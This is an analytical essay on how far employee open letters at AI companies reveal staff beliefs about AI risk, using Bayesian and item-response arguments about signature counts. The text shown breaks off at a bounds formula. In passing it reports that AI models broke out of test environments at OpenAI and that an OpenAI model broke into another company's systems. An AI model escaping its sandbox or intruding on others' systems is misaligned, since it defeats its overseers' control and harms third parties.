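# Employee open letters as evidence of what staff at AI developers believe about risk

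## What a signature can say about a belief

An employee open letter is a public text that some of a company's employees sign, usually to press their employer or a government for change. AI developers here are companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Their staff have signed such letters since at least 2018, when thousands of Google workers protested against the company's work on drone imagery for the Pentagon. Later letters dealt with the firing of a chief executive, whistleblowing, a California bill, military use of AI and the pace of AI research.

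Outsiders read these letters to learn how worried the people who build AI are, and whether that worry differs between companies, though most signers never set out to report this. The answer matters because staff know things that the public does not. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024) states that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and that they have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. If insiders are alarmed, outsiders may learn something about information they cannot see.

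Here, *risk belief* means how likely, how near and how severe a person thinks serious harm from AI is. A group's *belief distribution* is how many of its members hold each degree of that belief. An outsider wants to know the belief distribution at each company, and can't learn it from an average or a chief executive's speech.

Open letters are convenient evidence because they are public and dated, and often list names and employers, so anyone can count the signers. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026, staff asked the US government to help develop ways of controlling the speed of AI research. On the day it was published, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the full list of signers into *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. It has 1,134 signers, 867 of them named, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Many gave job titles.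 The signers include several chief scientists, but also a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, so "the people who build AI" describes them only loosely.

Commentators drew large conclusions from this list within days. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presented the signatures as part of a "chilling consensus" among America's AI architects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, took them to show that many employees expect automated AI research to speed up soon and "are terrified of what might happen next". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that they were concerned but did not want a pause. The names alone could not have shown that signers were terrified or that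 they did not want a pause.

### The main letters

| Letter | Date | Addressee | Request | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter | April 2018 | Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai | Cancel the drone-imagery project; adopt a policy never to build warfare technology | Over 3,100 in April; over 4,600 by June |
| OpenAI petition | November 2023 | OpenAI's board | Resign; reinstate Sam Altman and Greg Brockman | 747 of 770 staff |
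| *A Right to Warn* | 4 June 2024 | Advanced AI companies | Four commitments protecting staff who raise risk-related concerns | 13 |
| SB 1047 letter | September 2024 | Public statement; bill before Governor Gavin Newsom | Enact California's AI safety bill | About 120 |
| *We Will Not Be Divided* | February 2026 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Refuse Pentagon demands to use models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight | Over 200 on 27 February; nearly 1,000 later |
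| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026 | US government | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,134 at launch; 1,324 by early August |

Most of these totals depend on the day they were counted, and an early count partly reflects how fast the link to a letter spread. For the Maven letter, The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* reported more than 3,100 signatures, Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) about 4,000, and a Reuters report in Firstpost, *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018), more than 4,600. *We Will Not Be Divided* grew faster. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted over 200 names, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* over 450, and TechRadar's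 *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* nearly a thousand. *Pacing the Frontier* rose from 1,134 signatures in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* to 1,324 in a figure the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog.

Signatories described as "employees" may also include people who have left. Eight of the 13 people behind *A Right to Warn* had already left the developer in question. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* attributed the SB 1047 letter to around 120 "current and former" employees. Later that month, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed these supporters only as "120+ employees at frontier AI companies".

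### Risk belief, policy preference, loyalty

A signer may be expressing a risk belief, a *policy preference* (a view about what a company or government should do), or *loyalty or protest* (a stand for or against particular people, an employer or a decision). A signer can express all three at once, so an observer who wants to know only the risk belief has to separate it from the other two.

In the passages that Axios quoted, the SB 1047 letter states a belief and a policy view in separate sentences. The belief is that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons. The policy view is that companies can feasibly test for such harms and ought to put reasonable safeguards in place. Someone could accept the belief and still think a state law is the wrong remedy. Someone else could doubt that the danger is near but back the bill because testing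 looks cheap. If only the second person signs, a reader who infers beliefs about risk from the signatures will be wrong about both people.

Company heads separated the two in public in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, it drew leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell but no leader of an AI company except Elon Musk. Two months later Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement, which Time printed whole, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The sentence names a risk and no measure against it. An observer who had taken their absence from the pause letter as a sign that they thought AI safe would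 have been wrong by June. (They also had commercial reasons to dislike a pause, which is another thing that a missing signature does not reveal.)

The OpenAI petition is the clearest case of loyalty and protest. The board had fired Altman, and the staff's complaint was about how the directors had behaved and who should run the company. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced a passage in which the signers called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI and said they might leave for Microsoft. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quoted a further complaint, that the board had replaced the interim chief executive "against the best interests of the company". None of these complaints is about how dangerous AI is. By the count in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 97%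 of the staff signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who sat on the board that had fired Altman and had just apologised for his part in it. An outsider can probably learn less about risk beliefs from this letter than from any other in the table, even though it has the highest known share of signers.

The Maven letter is harder to classify. Its best-known line, as reprinted in IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018), is the moral claim that Google should not be in the business of war. The signers also warned of damage to Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, so a person could have signed out of concern for the company's reputation. Firstpost adds that the dissidents cited the risks of using an immature technology in lethal situations. That is a belief about risk, but it concerns one use of AI and is very different from the loss of control that worried later signers.

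Even when a letter states a belief about risk, signers can hold that belief with very different strength. Seventy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signers left public comments, which akrolsmir copied along with the names. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that humanity must coordinate to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down if it became so. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected good outcomes but thought the chance of catastrophic ones was high enough to take seriously. All three count equally in the signature total. The commenters were self-selected and make up about 6% of the list, so their comments show that signers' views vary widely but not how common each view is.

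### The signing rule

All of this fits a simple rule, which the later sections use throughout. A person signs if the letter reaches them and if

agreement + hoped-for effect + social reward > cost.

*Reach* is the share of eligible staff who saw the letter and could sign it before the organisers published or closed it. A researcher who was on leave while the letter was open is missing from the list, whatever they believe.

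*Agreement* is how far the person believes what the text states, and it is mainly through agreement that beliefs about risk affect the decision to sign. *Hoped-for effect* is what the person thinks the letter might achieve and how much they want it. It can lead people to sign despite doubts about the substance. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, commented that an attempt to pace AI development could do more harm than good, but he signed so that any attempt would at least follow careful research and planning. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge about a possible need for coordination, a reason that concerns other people's beliefs as much as his own.

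*Social reward* covers the approval of colleagues and relief from their pressure. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* wrote that signing the 2023 petition seemed to be a way to avert disaster with no downside, that colleagues were pushy, and that there was a growing sense that signing "is just what an OpenAI employee does". *Cost* ranges from a few minutes' attention to the loss of a job or shares. Hilton and colleagues wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation, and six of the 13 withheld their names. About half the signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* were anonymous when Engadget counted them, compared with just under a quarter of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Anonymity lowers the cost but also gives up some of the social reward.

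Treating the decision to sign as a sum of motives and drawbacks is a simplification. It puts very different motives on one scale, and an observer cannot work out their values from a list of names. The sum is useful as a reminder that a signature does not always reflect a person's belief. Someone only mildly worried about AI may sign if the social rewards are large enough, and someone frightened of AI may not sign if the drawbacks are serious enough.

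### How far to change one's mind

How much an observer should learn from a signature is a question for Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is the rate at which worried people sign divided by the rate at which unworried people sign. If both groups sign equally often, the ratio is 1, and a signature should not change an observer's estimate of whether the signer is worried. A signature is strong evidence of worry only if unworried people rarely sign, even when most worried people do.

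Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 30% are worried about AI and 70% are not. (The numbers are invented, and worry is really a matter of degree.) If 20% of the worried staff and 2% of the others sign an open letter, it will have 60 worried signers and 14 unworried ones. Before seeing the list, an observer who knew the company's make-up would put the odds that a given employee is worried at 3:7. Worried staff are ten times as likely to sign, a likelihood ratio of 10, so the odds for someone on the list are 30:7, or a probability of 81%.

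The other 926 people did not sign. Worried staff stay silent 80% of the time and unworried staff 98% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for silence is 0.80 divided by 0.98, or about 0.82. This is close to 1, so silence barely changes the odds that a person is worried. Of the non-signers, 240 are worried, or 26%, compared with 30% of the whole company. The observer therefore learns far less about each non-signer than about each signer. Worried non-signers also outnumber worried signers by four to one, so "only 7% of staff signed" would be a very poor summary of how many people at this company are worried.

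This asymmetry arises because signing is rare, and it reverses when nearly everyone signs. Suppose, again with invented rates, that 98% of the unworried and 95% of the worried had signed a petition like OpenAI's. If 30% of staff are worried, as before, then 97% of staff signed. A signature lowers the probability that an employee is worried only from 30% to 29%, while not signing raises it to 52%. An outsider should therefore ask about the few who didn't sign.

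Inferring staff beliefs from the number of signatures is harder, unless the signing rates are known. In the first example, 7.4% of staff signed. Subtracting the 2% that would sign if nobody were worried, then dividing by the 18-point gap between the two groups' rates, shows that 30% are worried. Without the rates, the count is consistent with almost any share of worried staff. Even if the rate for unworried staff is fixed at 2%, the same 74 signatures could come from a company where 10% are worried and 56% of those sign, or from one where 60% are worried and 11% of those sign. An observer can set bounds on what the non-signers think, but narrowing them requires the signing rates, and estimating those requires other evidence of what people privately believe.

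Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Andrew Trask, whose tally Mowshowitz reprinted, divided the *Pacing the Frontier* signatures by headcounts from LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. The fivefold gap between the top and bottom figures need not reflect a gap in worry. Suppose a second invented company also has 30% of its staff worried, but the letter reached fewer people there or signing was harder, so that 4% of the worried staff and 0.4% of the others sign. The likelihood ratio is still 10, so a signature is equally strong evidence of worry at both companies. Yet only 1.5% of the second company's staff sign, a fifth of the first company's share. Trask's figures could therefore reflect more worry among Anthropic's staff, or equal worry at companies that differed in how easy it was to sign.

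## How the wording decides who can sign

An open letter is like a survey with one question and "yes" as the only possible answer. Employees who disagree, agree with only half of the text, or never saw the letter are all missing from the signatures, so readers can't tell them apart. The organisers also choose the wording, which determines how worried an employee has to be to sign sincerely.

The *signing bar* is the least concern or agreement a person needs to sign a letter. Almost anyone at an AI developer could sign "AI carries some risks", but very few could sign "AI will probably kill us all and my employer should shut down tomorrow". A count of signatures means little unless the reader knows where the letter falls between those two statements.

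### The letter as an exam question

Exam designers have a similar problem, because whether a pupil answers correctly depends on the question as well as on the pupil. They handle it with item-response theory, a family of statistical models that puts pupils and questions on one scale. Applied to a letter, the standard model is

P(sign) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

P(sign) is the probability that a person signs, θ (theta) is the person's level of concern, and b is the signing bar, the level of concern at which a person has a 50% chance of signing. The number a measures how sharply the text separates people above the bar from people below it.

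If concern is scored from 0 to 10 and a letter's bar is at 4, a person at 4 has a 50% chance of signing. The parameter a sets how sharply the chance of signing rises with concern. If a is 3, a person at 5 signs with a probability of 95% and a person at 3 with a probability of 5%, a likelihood ratio of about 20. If a is 0.5, the probabilities are 62% and 38%, and the ratio is about 1.6. If a is zero, concern makes no difference to who signs. The 2023 OpenAI petition was about who should run the company, so its a for concern about AI risk was probably close to zero.

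Even a letter with perfectly precise wording shows only the share of people whose concern is above one threshold on the scale. Suppose two companies have 1,000 people each. At company A, 400 people have a concern level of 3 and 600 have a level of 5. At company B, 400 are at 1, 300 are at 5 and 300 are at 9. Everyone reads every letter, signing has no drawbacks, and people sign exactly when their concern is above the letter's threshold.

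| Signing bar | Signatures at company A | Signatures at company B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 4 | 600 | 600 |
| 8 | 0 | 300 |

B has 300 people near the top of the scale and A has none, but B also has 400 people who are hardly worried at all. An observer who saw only the letter with its bar at 4 would miss this and call the two companies equally worried. Finding this out takes letters with different bars, each of which adds a single point to the belief distribution. A less sharp letter makes things worse. With a at 1, the letter with its bar at 4 would draw about 546 signatures at A and 536 at B. The companies would still look alike, and about a fifth of A's signers would be below the bar.

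Exam designers can estimate a and b because many pupils answer many questions. A letter yields only one answer per person, so nobody can work out a, b and the spread of concern from the total. Fear of losing their jobs also makes people less likely to sign, just as a more demanding text does, and the total can't be used to tell these effects apart. Reading the text closely is therefore the only direct way to judge how much of a low count is due to the wording.

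### The text of *Pacing the Frontier*

The July 2026 statement is about 150 words long, and Mowshowitz reprinted it in full. A sincere signer has to accept roughly three things: that automating AI research carries "a real risk" that progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, that society "may need the option to buy time", and that the US government should support an international effort to build the tools for pacing that research. A signer does not have to believe that today's systems are dangerous, that anyone should slow down now, or that a catastrophe is likely. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted at the time that the text does not call for a stop or a pause, only for a way to slow down if that becomes necessary.

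The drafters made the letter easy to sign. They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". They asked for preparation, and the words "may need" and "option" leave open whether anyone would ever use the result. They also left out extinction. They gave no number for "a real risk", so someone who puts the chance of losing control at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% can both sign.

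Mowshowitz defended all of this. He would have gone further himself, but he thinks many different beliefs about AI each justify laying the groundwork, so he saw no reason to make signers endorse a particular one. He judged that the drafters could not have said more without losing signers.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, went through the text clause by clause and called it soft-pedalling. He replied to the opening line, that a better future "is not guaranteed", that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it. He called the sentence about losing control solid. But he objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential" because it presents AI as a good thing that needs some extra care, and he doubted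 that security measures or oversight would help much once AI systems were improving themselves. He would have written that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Mowshowitz agreed with that sentence but preferred the published one because he thought "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. That is a guess, since nobody circulated the other version, but remarks he collected from some signers support it. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who opposes stopping AI development, called this the first letter of its sort that seemed "meaningfully reasonable".

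Soares's most useful criticism for anyone counting signatures concerns the words "emerging risks". He suspected that the public would think of models breaking out of their test environments, which had just happened at OpenAI, while signers would think of machines that replicate, improve themselves and crowd out humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate. It may well have been good politics, but it also lets people with very different beliefs sign the same words, which means a low value of a in the formula.

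Both men agree that signing the text commits a person to less than either of them believes. This is in tension with Mowshowitz's conclusion that many employees are terrified, because the features he praises are meant to let people who are not terrified sign too.

A mildly worded statement might also lose the most concerned employees. Under the formula, more concern always makes a signature more likely, but someone who wants a ban could find a request for tools too weak to support. However, Soares was glad that the statement existed, and some very frightened employees did sign it.

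### Seventy signers in their own words

The 70 public comments that akrolsmir copied give some idea of how far the signers' views went beyond the minimum needed to sign. They fall into four groups by what the commenter wanted. Several comments are borderline, so the counts are approximate.

By far the largest group, 46 people, warned of a danger or of the race between companies, or asked for coordination, oversight or the option of slowing down, but did not say that a slowdown should start now. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic (the stage that produces the base models behind Claude), wrote that the models do more of the work every month. He did not know what the limit would be and thought it prudent to be able to slow down deliberately. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban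 in the near future, and wanted to build the trust and infrastructure for it beforehand. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a platform for safety evaluations at Meta, expected superhuman AI in three to ten years and compared facing it to playing chess against a superintelligence: "You will just lose." So even people who do not ask for an immediate slowdown can be very afraid.

Ten people either wanted the world to slow down now or condemned the present course. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic was "quite scared" of the pace, which he had not expected even a year earlier. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager in operations at Anthropic, made the harshest comment. She wrote that the industry is trying to build things smarter than humans when nobody knows how to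 keep them under control or aligned with human wellbeing, which she called "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

Nine people signed with a reservation. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, is the one who did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but he said faster AI research could make it so within a couple of years. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing heavy-handed and said the world might never need it. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he was wary of how any government might use the technology. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, asked what the ability to "deliberately pace" AI would even mean.

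The remaining five comments were too short or too general to place. One reads, in full, "Think of all we love".

Nearly all the commenters accept what the text requires of them. They disagree about questions beyond it: whether the danger has already arrived, whether a slowdown would help, and who should be in charge of one. The Decoder therefore goes a little too far in concluding from comments like these that signing does not mean agreement. Because the text requires so little, people with views as different as those of Hadfield and Edwards-Appell, who work for the same company, could both sign it.

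The signers who left comments aren't representative of all signers, so their comments don't show that a seventh of all signers want a slowdown now. By akrolsmir's list, 14 of the 62 signers from Meta (23%) left a comment, compared with 8% at Google, 5% at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic. Meta's staff are therefore heavily over-represented among the comments, and Anthropic's are under-represented. Anonymous signers rarely commented. Only 5 of the 267 did, compared with 65 of the 867 who gave their names.

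The commenters probably also differ from other signers in what they think. Writing a comment takes time, and someone who simply agrees with the text has little to add. People who are frightened, or who have doubts they want colleagues to know about, have more to say, so both groups may be over-represented. The comments would also omit some motives. None of the 70 commenters wrote that they signed because everyone on their team had, but people would be unlikely to admit that under their own names.

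### A pause, extinction and a ban

Campaigners have asked people in the same industry to sign other letters, with different demands. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 called for an "immediate pause" of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, as quoted in ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. For staff at a leading developer, signing meant asking their own employer to stop its main project. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Altman objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that it was helpful for people to begin debating different approaches to safety, without committing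 the company to anything.

It is harder to establish how many ordinary lab employees signed the pause letter. Coverage concentrated on a few famous names, as Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained soon afterwards. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they set out to learn what the less famous signers thought. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. About a quarter of those contacted responded. The students received 37 contributions and spoke in person with 21 signatories. The paper was coursework and was not peer reviewed, and the people it quotes by name are mostly academics, with some executives and engineers. It is of little use as a sample of lab staff, but it is unusually direct evidence of how a signer's beliefs can differ from the letter's text.

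Almost none of the interviewed signatories had much hope of getting a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand came closest to describing the typical attitude. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so a person weighs it up, and that on average the sentiment matched his own.

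The signatories of the moratorium letter wanted to be heard. Some hoped to give companies a reason to be cautious, and others hoped to alert regulators or the public. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy with the letter's side effects even if the moratorium failed. Struckman and Kupiec found that everyone believed AI development was going too fast to be left alone, which is a much weaker claim than the text they signed.

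Signing bars are therefore less strict than a close reading suggests. They are defined by sincere agreement, but people also sign texts they only half believe when they like the likely effect. Anyone who assumed that every signer of the pause letter wanted a pause and feared a catastrophe would have been wrong about most of these interviewees. Lab employees may read more carefully, since signing a letter about their own employer can be riskier for them than for a professor. But Danny Sawyer's comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, that pacing could do more harm than good, shows that some of them reason the same way.

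The extinction-risk statement of May 2023 was about an alarming subject but included almost no request. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind it, told Meyer that in a longer text the core message can get lost and "people might object to small details". Meyer thought the lack of detail had attracted the company heads, who could stress the power of their technology without limiting their own options. Signers also didn't need to think extinction was likely. Someone who put the chance at 1% could sincerely agree that reducing it should be a global priority, as could someone who put it at 50%.

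The lab staff who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati, John Schulman and the policy researcher Miles Brundage from OpenAI; Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Daniela Amodei from Anthropic; and many research scientists from Google DeepMind. But the page sorts signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", so it is more a list of prominent people than a poll of staff. Few signers came from Meta. The published names include two of its employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, had not signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that none of the company's leaders had.

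The October 2025 statement on superintelligence commits its signers to the strongest position of these texts. It calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, but hardly any came from the leading labs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them in corporate leadership, and nobody at Meta or xAI.

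Nine months later, more than a thousand people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Part of the gap between 15 and a thousand surely comes from staff who want tools for slowing AI but not a ban on superintelligence. Dean Ball, for example, criticised the 2025 statement for not specifying how a moratorium would work. In 2026, as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, he signed the request for tools, and he wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary. But the 2025 organisers also wanted a broad public coalition of Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians, whereas the 2026 statement was for lab employees. AI had also advanced in the meantime, and an OpenAI model had just broken into another company's systems. An observer can't tell how much of the increase came from the less demanding wording, how much from better organising and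 how much from people changing their minds.

The texts also cannot be ranked on a single scale. Signing the extinction statement requires belief in a more severe danger than signing *Pacing the Frontier* does, but support for less government action. An employee who fears extinction and distrusts governments could sign only the extinction statement, while one who expects social disruption and likes treaties might sign only *Pacing the Frontier*. Properly measuring how staff beliefs are distributed would require circulating a series of letters about the same harm and remedy, each a little stronger than the last, to the same people at about the same time, and campaigners have no reason to do this.

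Comparing names across lists is a partial substitute. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Rif A. Saurous of Google signed the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*, and both are also individual signatories of a call for international "red lines" on AI. Leo Gao and Gabriel Wu of OpenAI and Daniel Ziegler and Fabien Roger of Anthropic signed the red lines call too, as well as *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. An observer knows more about these people than about someone who signed once. Comparing names also shows when signatories change employers. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein signed the extinction statement in 2023 as a Google DeepMind scientist and *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 as an Anthropic employee. When worried people change jobs, one company's count can rise and another's fall without anyone becoming more or less worried.

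### Nothing for the unworried to sign

Signing any of these texts expresses concern. An employee who thinks that AI is safe enough, or that progress is too slow, can only decline to sign. An exam with only hard questions has the same weakness, because it separates the good pupils from the very good ones but reveals almost nothing about everyone else. In the invented companies above, a letter with its bar at 4 does not distinguish the 400 people at A who are just below it from the 400 at B who are barely worried.

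Lab employees who worry more about other harms might also be deeply concerned about AI and still not sign a sentence about extinction. Meyer quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who wanted attention on the harm that companies already do "in the name of 'A.I.'", and he was himself more worried about slow social damage than about extinction.

Texts from the other side of the argument exist, but their organisers have not asked staff to sign them. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter led by Microsoft defended AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, and argued that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed it and that OpenAI joined later. Because the signatories were companies, the letter does not show how their employees are divided. Employee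 signatures would not have shown who is unworried about risk either, because someone worried about safety can favour open models so that more outsiders can look for flaws.

A real counterpart would be an employee statement such as "present safeguards are adequate, and governments should not prepare to slow AI research". If 500 people at a company signed that and 500 of their colleagues signed *Pacing the Frontier*, outsiders would see a divided workforce instead of 500 worried people and many colleagues who have said nothing. The signatures would also give a rough minimum for the number of unworried staff, which no employee letter has done so far.

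## Who was asked, who was checked and what the total is a share of

An open letter can collect signatures only from people who hear about it. *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,100 names on the day it came out, so the organisers must have gathered most of them in private. The Next Web credits Bloomberg with first reporting that the letter was circulating. According to The Decoder, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, mentions only their "support". These reports do not explain which employees received the link or who sent it.

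### How the list grew

A letter that circulates in private probably passes from colleague to colleague, so one keen member can bring in half a team while another team never hears of it. The order of names in akrolsmir's copy hints that something like this happened at OpenAI. Of the last 33 people listed by name, 11 work there, and all 11, including a recruiter for safety research, give titles in safety, alignment or preparedness (OpenAI's word for work on catastrophic risks). Such titles are rare among OpenAI's other signers, so a random order would almost never produce this run. Perhaps somebody passed the link around the safety teams late in the collection. But the organisers clearly arranged some of the list, since the most senior people come first, and they may have grouped these names too.

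The number of signatories rose after launch day, when it was 1,134. The statement's website showed 1,171 by 29 July. Mowshowitz gave 1,224 that same day, and Nolan reported more than 1,200. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* reported 1,293 shortly before 1 August, and Willison gave 1,324 on 2 August. On 4 August the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer reported more than 1,300 in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). By then Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had joined the list.

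A letter's total can rise without more people deciding to sign. After the Center for AI Safety launched its extinction statement in 2023, its staff kept adding names for some time because they had to verify each signer and judge whether the person met their standard for publication. Some people who appear late on a list may therefore have signed early.

### Proof of employment

Organisers need some evidence that signers work where they claim to. The Center for AI Safety required people to confirm their signatures through a work email address. Axios (2026) reported that the organisers of *We Will Not Be Divided*, the letter on military AI, said they had verified every signature, including the anonymous ones. The text of *Pacing the Frontier* describes no such check, so readers have to trust the organisers about its 267 anonymous signers. Readers can look up most of the named signers, and some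 have confirmed that they signed, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whose remarks Mowshowitz collected.

Even a named entry may differ from what the signer submitted. An OpenAI employee known online as roon appears under that pseudonym. He said he had signed with his real name but the organisers decided "roon" was cooler.

The website describes all the signers as employees of frontier AI companies, which is slightly inaccurate. Ben Buchanan, one of Anthropic's signers, gives his role as consultant, and another signer works at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. An email check would catch an impostor, but it wouldn't distinguish a consultant with a company account from a permanent employee.

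False or doubtful entries would have to be very common to affect the comparison between companies. If one in twenty of Anthropic's signers did not work there, the company's share would drop from 9.8% to 9.3%. The estimate of how many people could have signed is a much larger source of error.

### Choosing a denominator

The share who signed is the number of signers divided by the number of people eligible to sign, the *denominator*. Andrew Trask based his shares on LinkedIn headcounts from 28 July.

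| Company | Signers | Headcount on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Trask counted the signers by searching the website for each company's name. His counts are a little higher than the 533, 330 and 191 in akrolsmir's copy from the same day. More people had probably signed by the time he looked, and a word search can also count someone twice, as with the signer whose entry reads "Google Cloud, Google". The difference hardly changes the shares, which are 9.6%, 3.2% and 1.9% with akrolsmir's counts.

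LinkedIn's headcounts are rougher. They include anyone whose profile names the company as an employer, which can mean contractors, interns and people who left but never updated the page, and they miss staff who have no profile. Axios reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had an estimated workforce of fewer than 10,000, which would make its share at least 3.5%. That estimate is close to LinkedIn's figure, and the company may have grown since then.

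The headcount used to calculate Anthropic's share comes only from LinkedIn. Even so, Anthropic's share would be higher than OpenAI's 3.3% unless Anthropic had at least about 16,300 employees, nearly three times LinkedIn's count.

Trask's figure for Google, 1.9%, is the least reliable because the signers and the headcount cover different groups. The signers come from all over Google and include a security officer at Google Cloud. The headcount of 10,219 can't be all of Google, since Axios put the staff of its parent company, Alphabet, at nearly 200,000. Mowshowitz read it as DeepMind's. If that's right, 1.9% is too high for DeepMind unless every Google signer works there, and its share is about 1% if half of them do. Most of Alphabet's staff have nothing to do with building frontier models, so the 0.1% found by dividing the 199 signers by Alphabet's headcount is a poor measure of opinion among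 AI developers.

The list doesn't show how many signers work at DeepMind. Only four entries in akrolsmir's copy mention it, and other signers, such as Nanda, work there but are listed only under "Google".

Each company also employs many people who do not build AI, so the share of its staff who sign depends partly on its mix of jobs. About a dozen signers work in sales or recruiting, most of them at Anthropic. Suppose that 15% of researchers and 1% of other staff sign at each of two invented companies. If researchers make up half the staff at the first company and a fifth at the second, 8% of staff will sign at the first and 3.8% at the second. The first will appear to have about twice the support, even though researchers are equally willing to sign at both companies, as are other staff. Correcting for this would require each company's research headcount and every signer's job title, but hundreds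 of signers gave no title.

### Bounds on agreement

The economist Charles Manski is known for asking what incomplete data can establish before anyone guesses at the missing part. The answer comes as *bounds*, the lowest and highest values that fit the data. Applied to an open letter, the calculation starts from

share who agree = s + (1 − s) × q.

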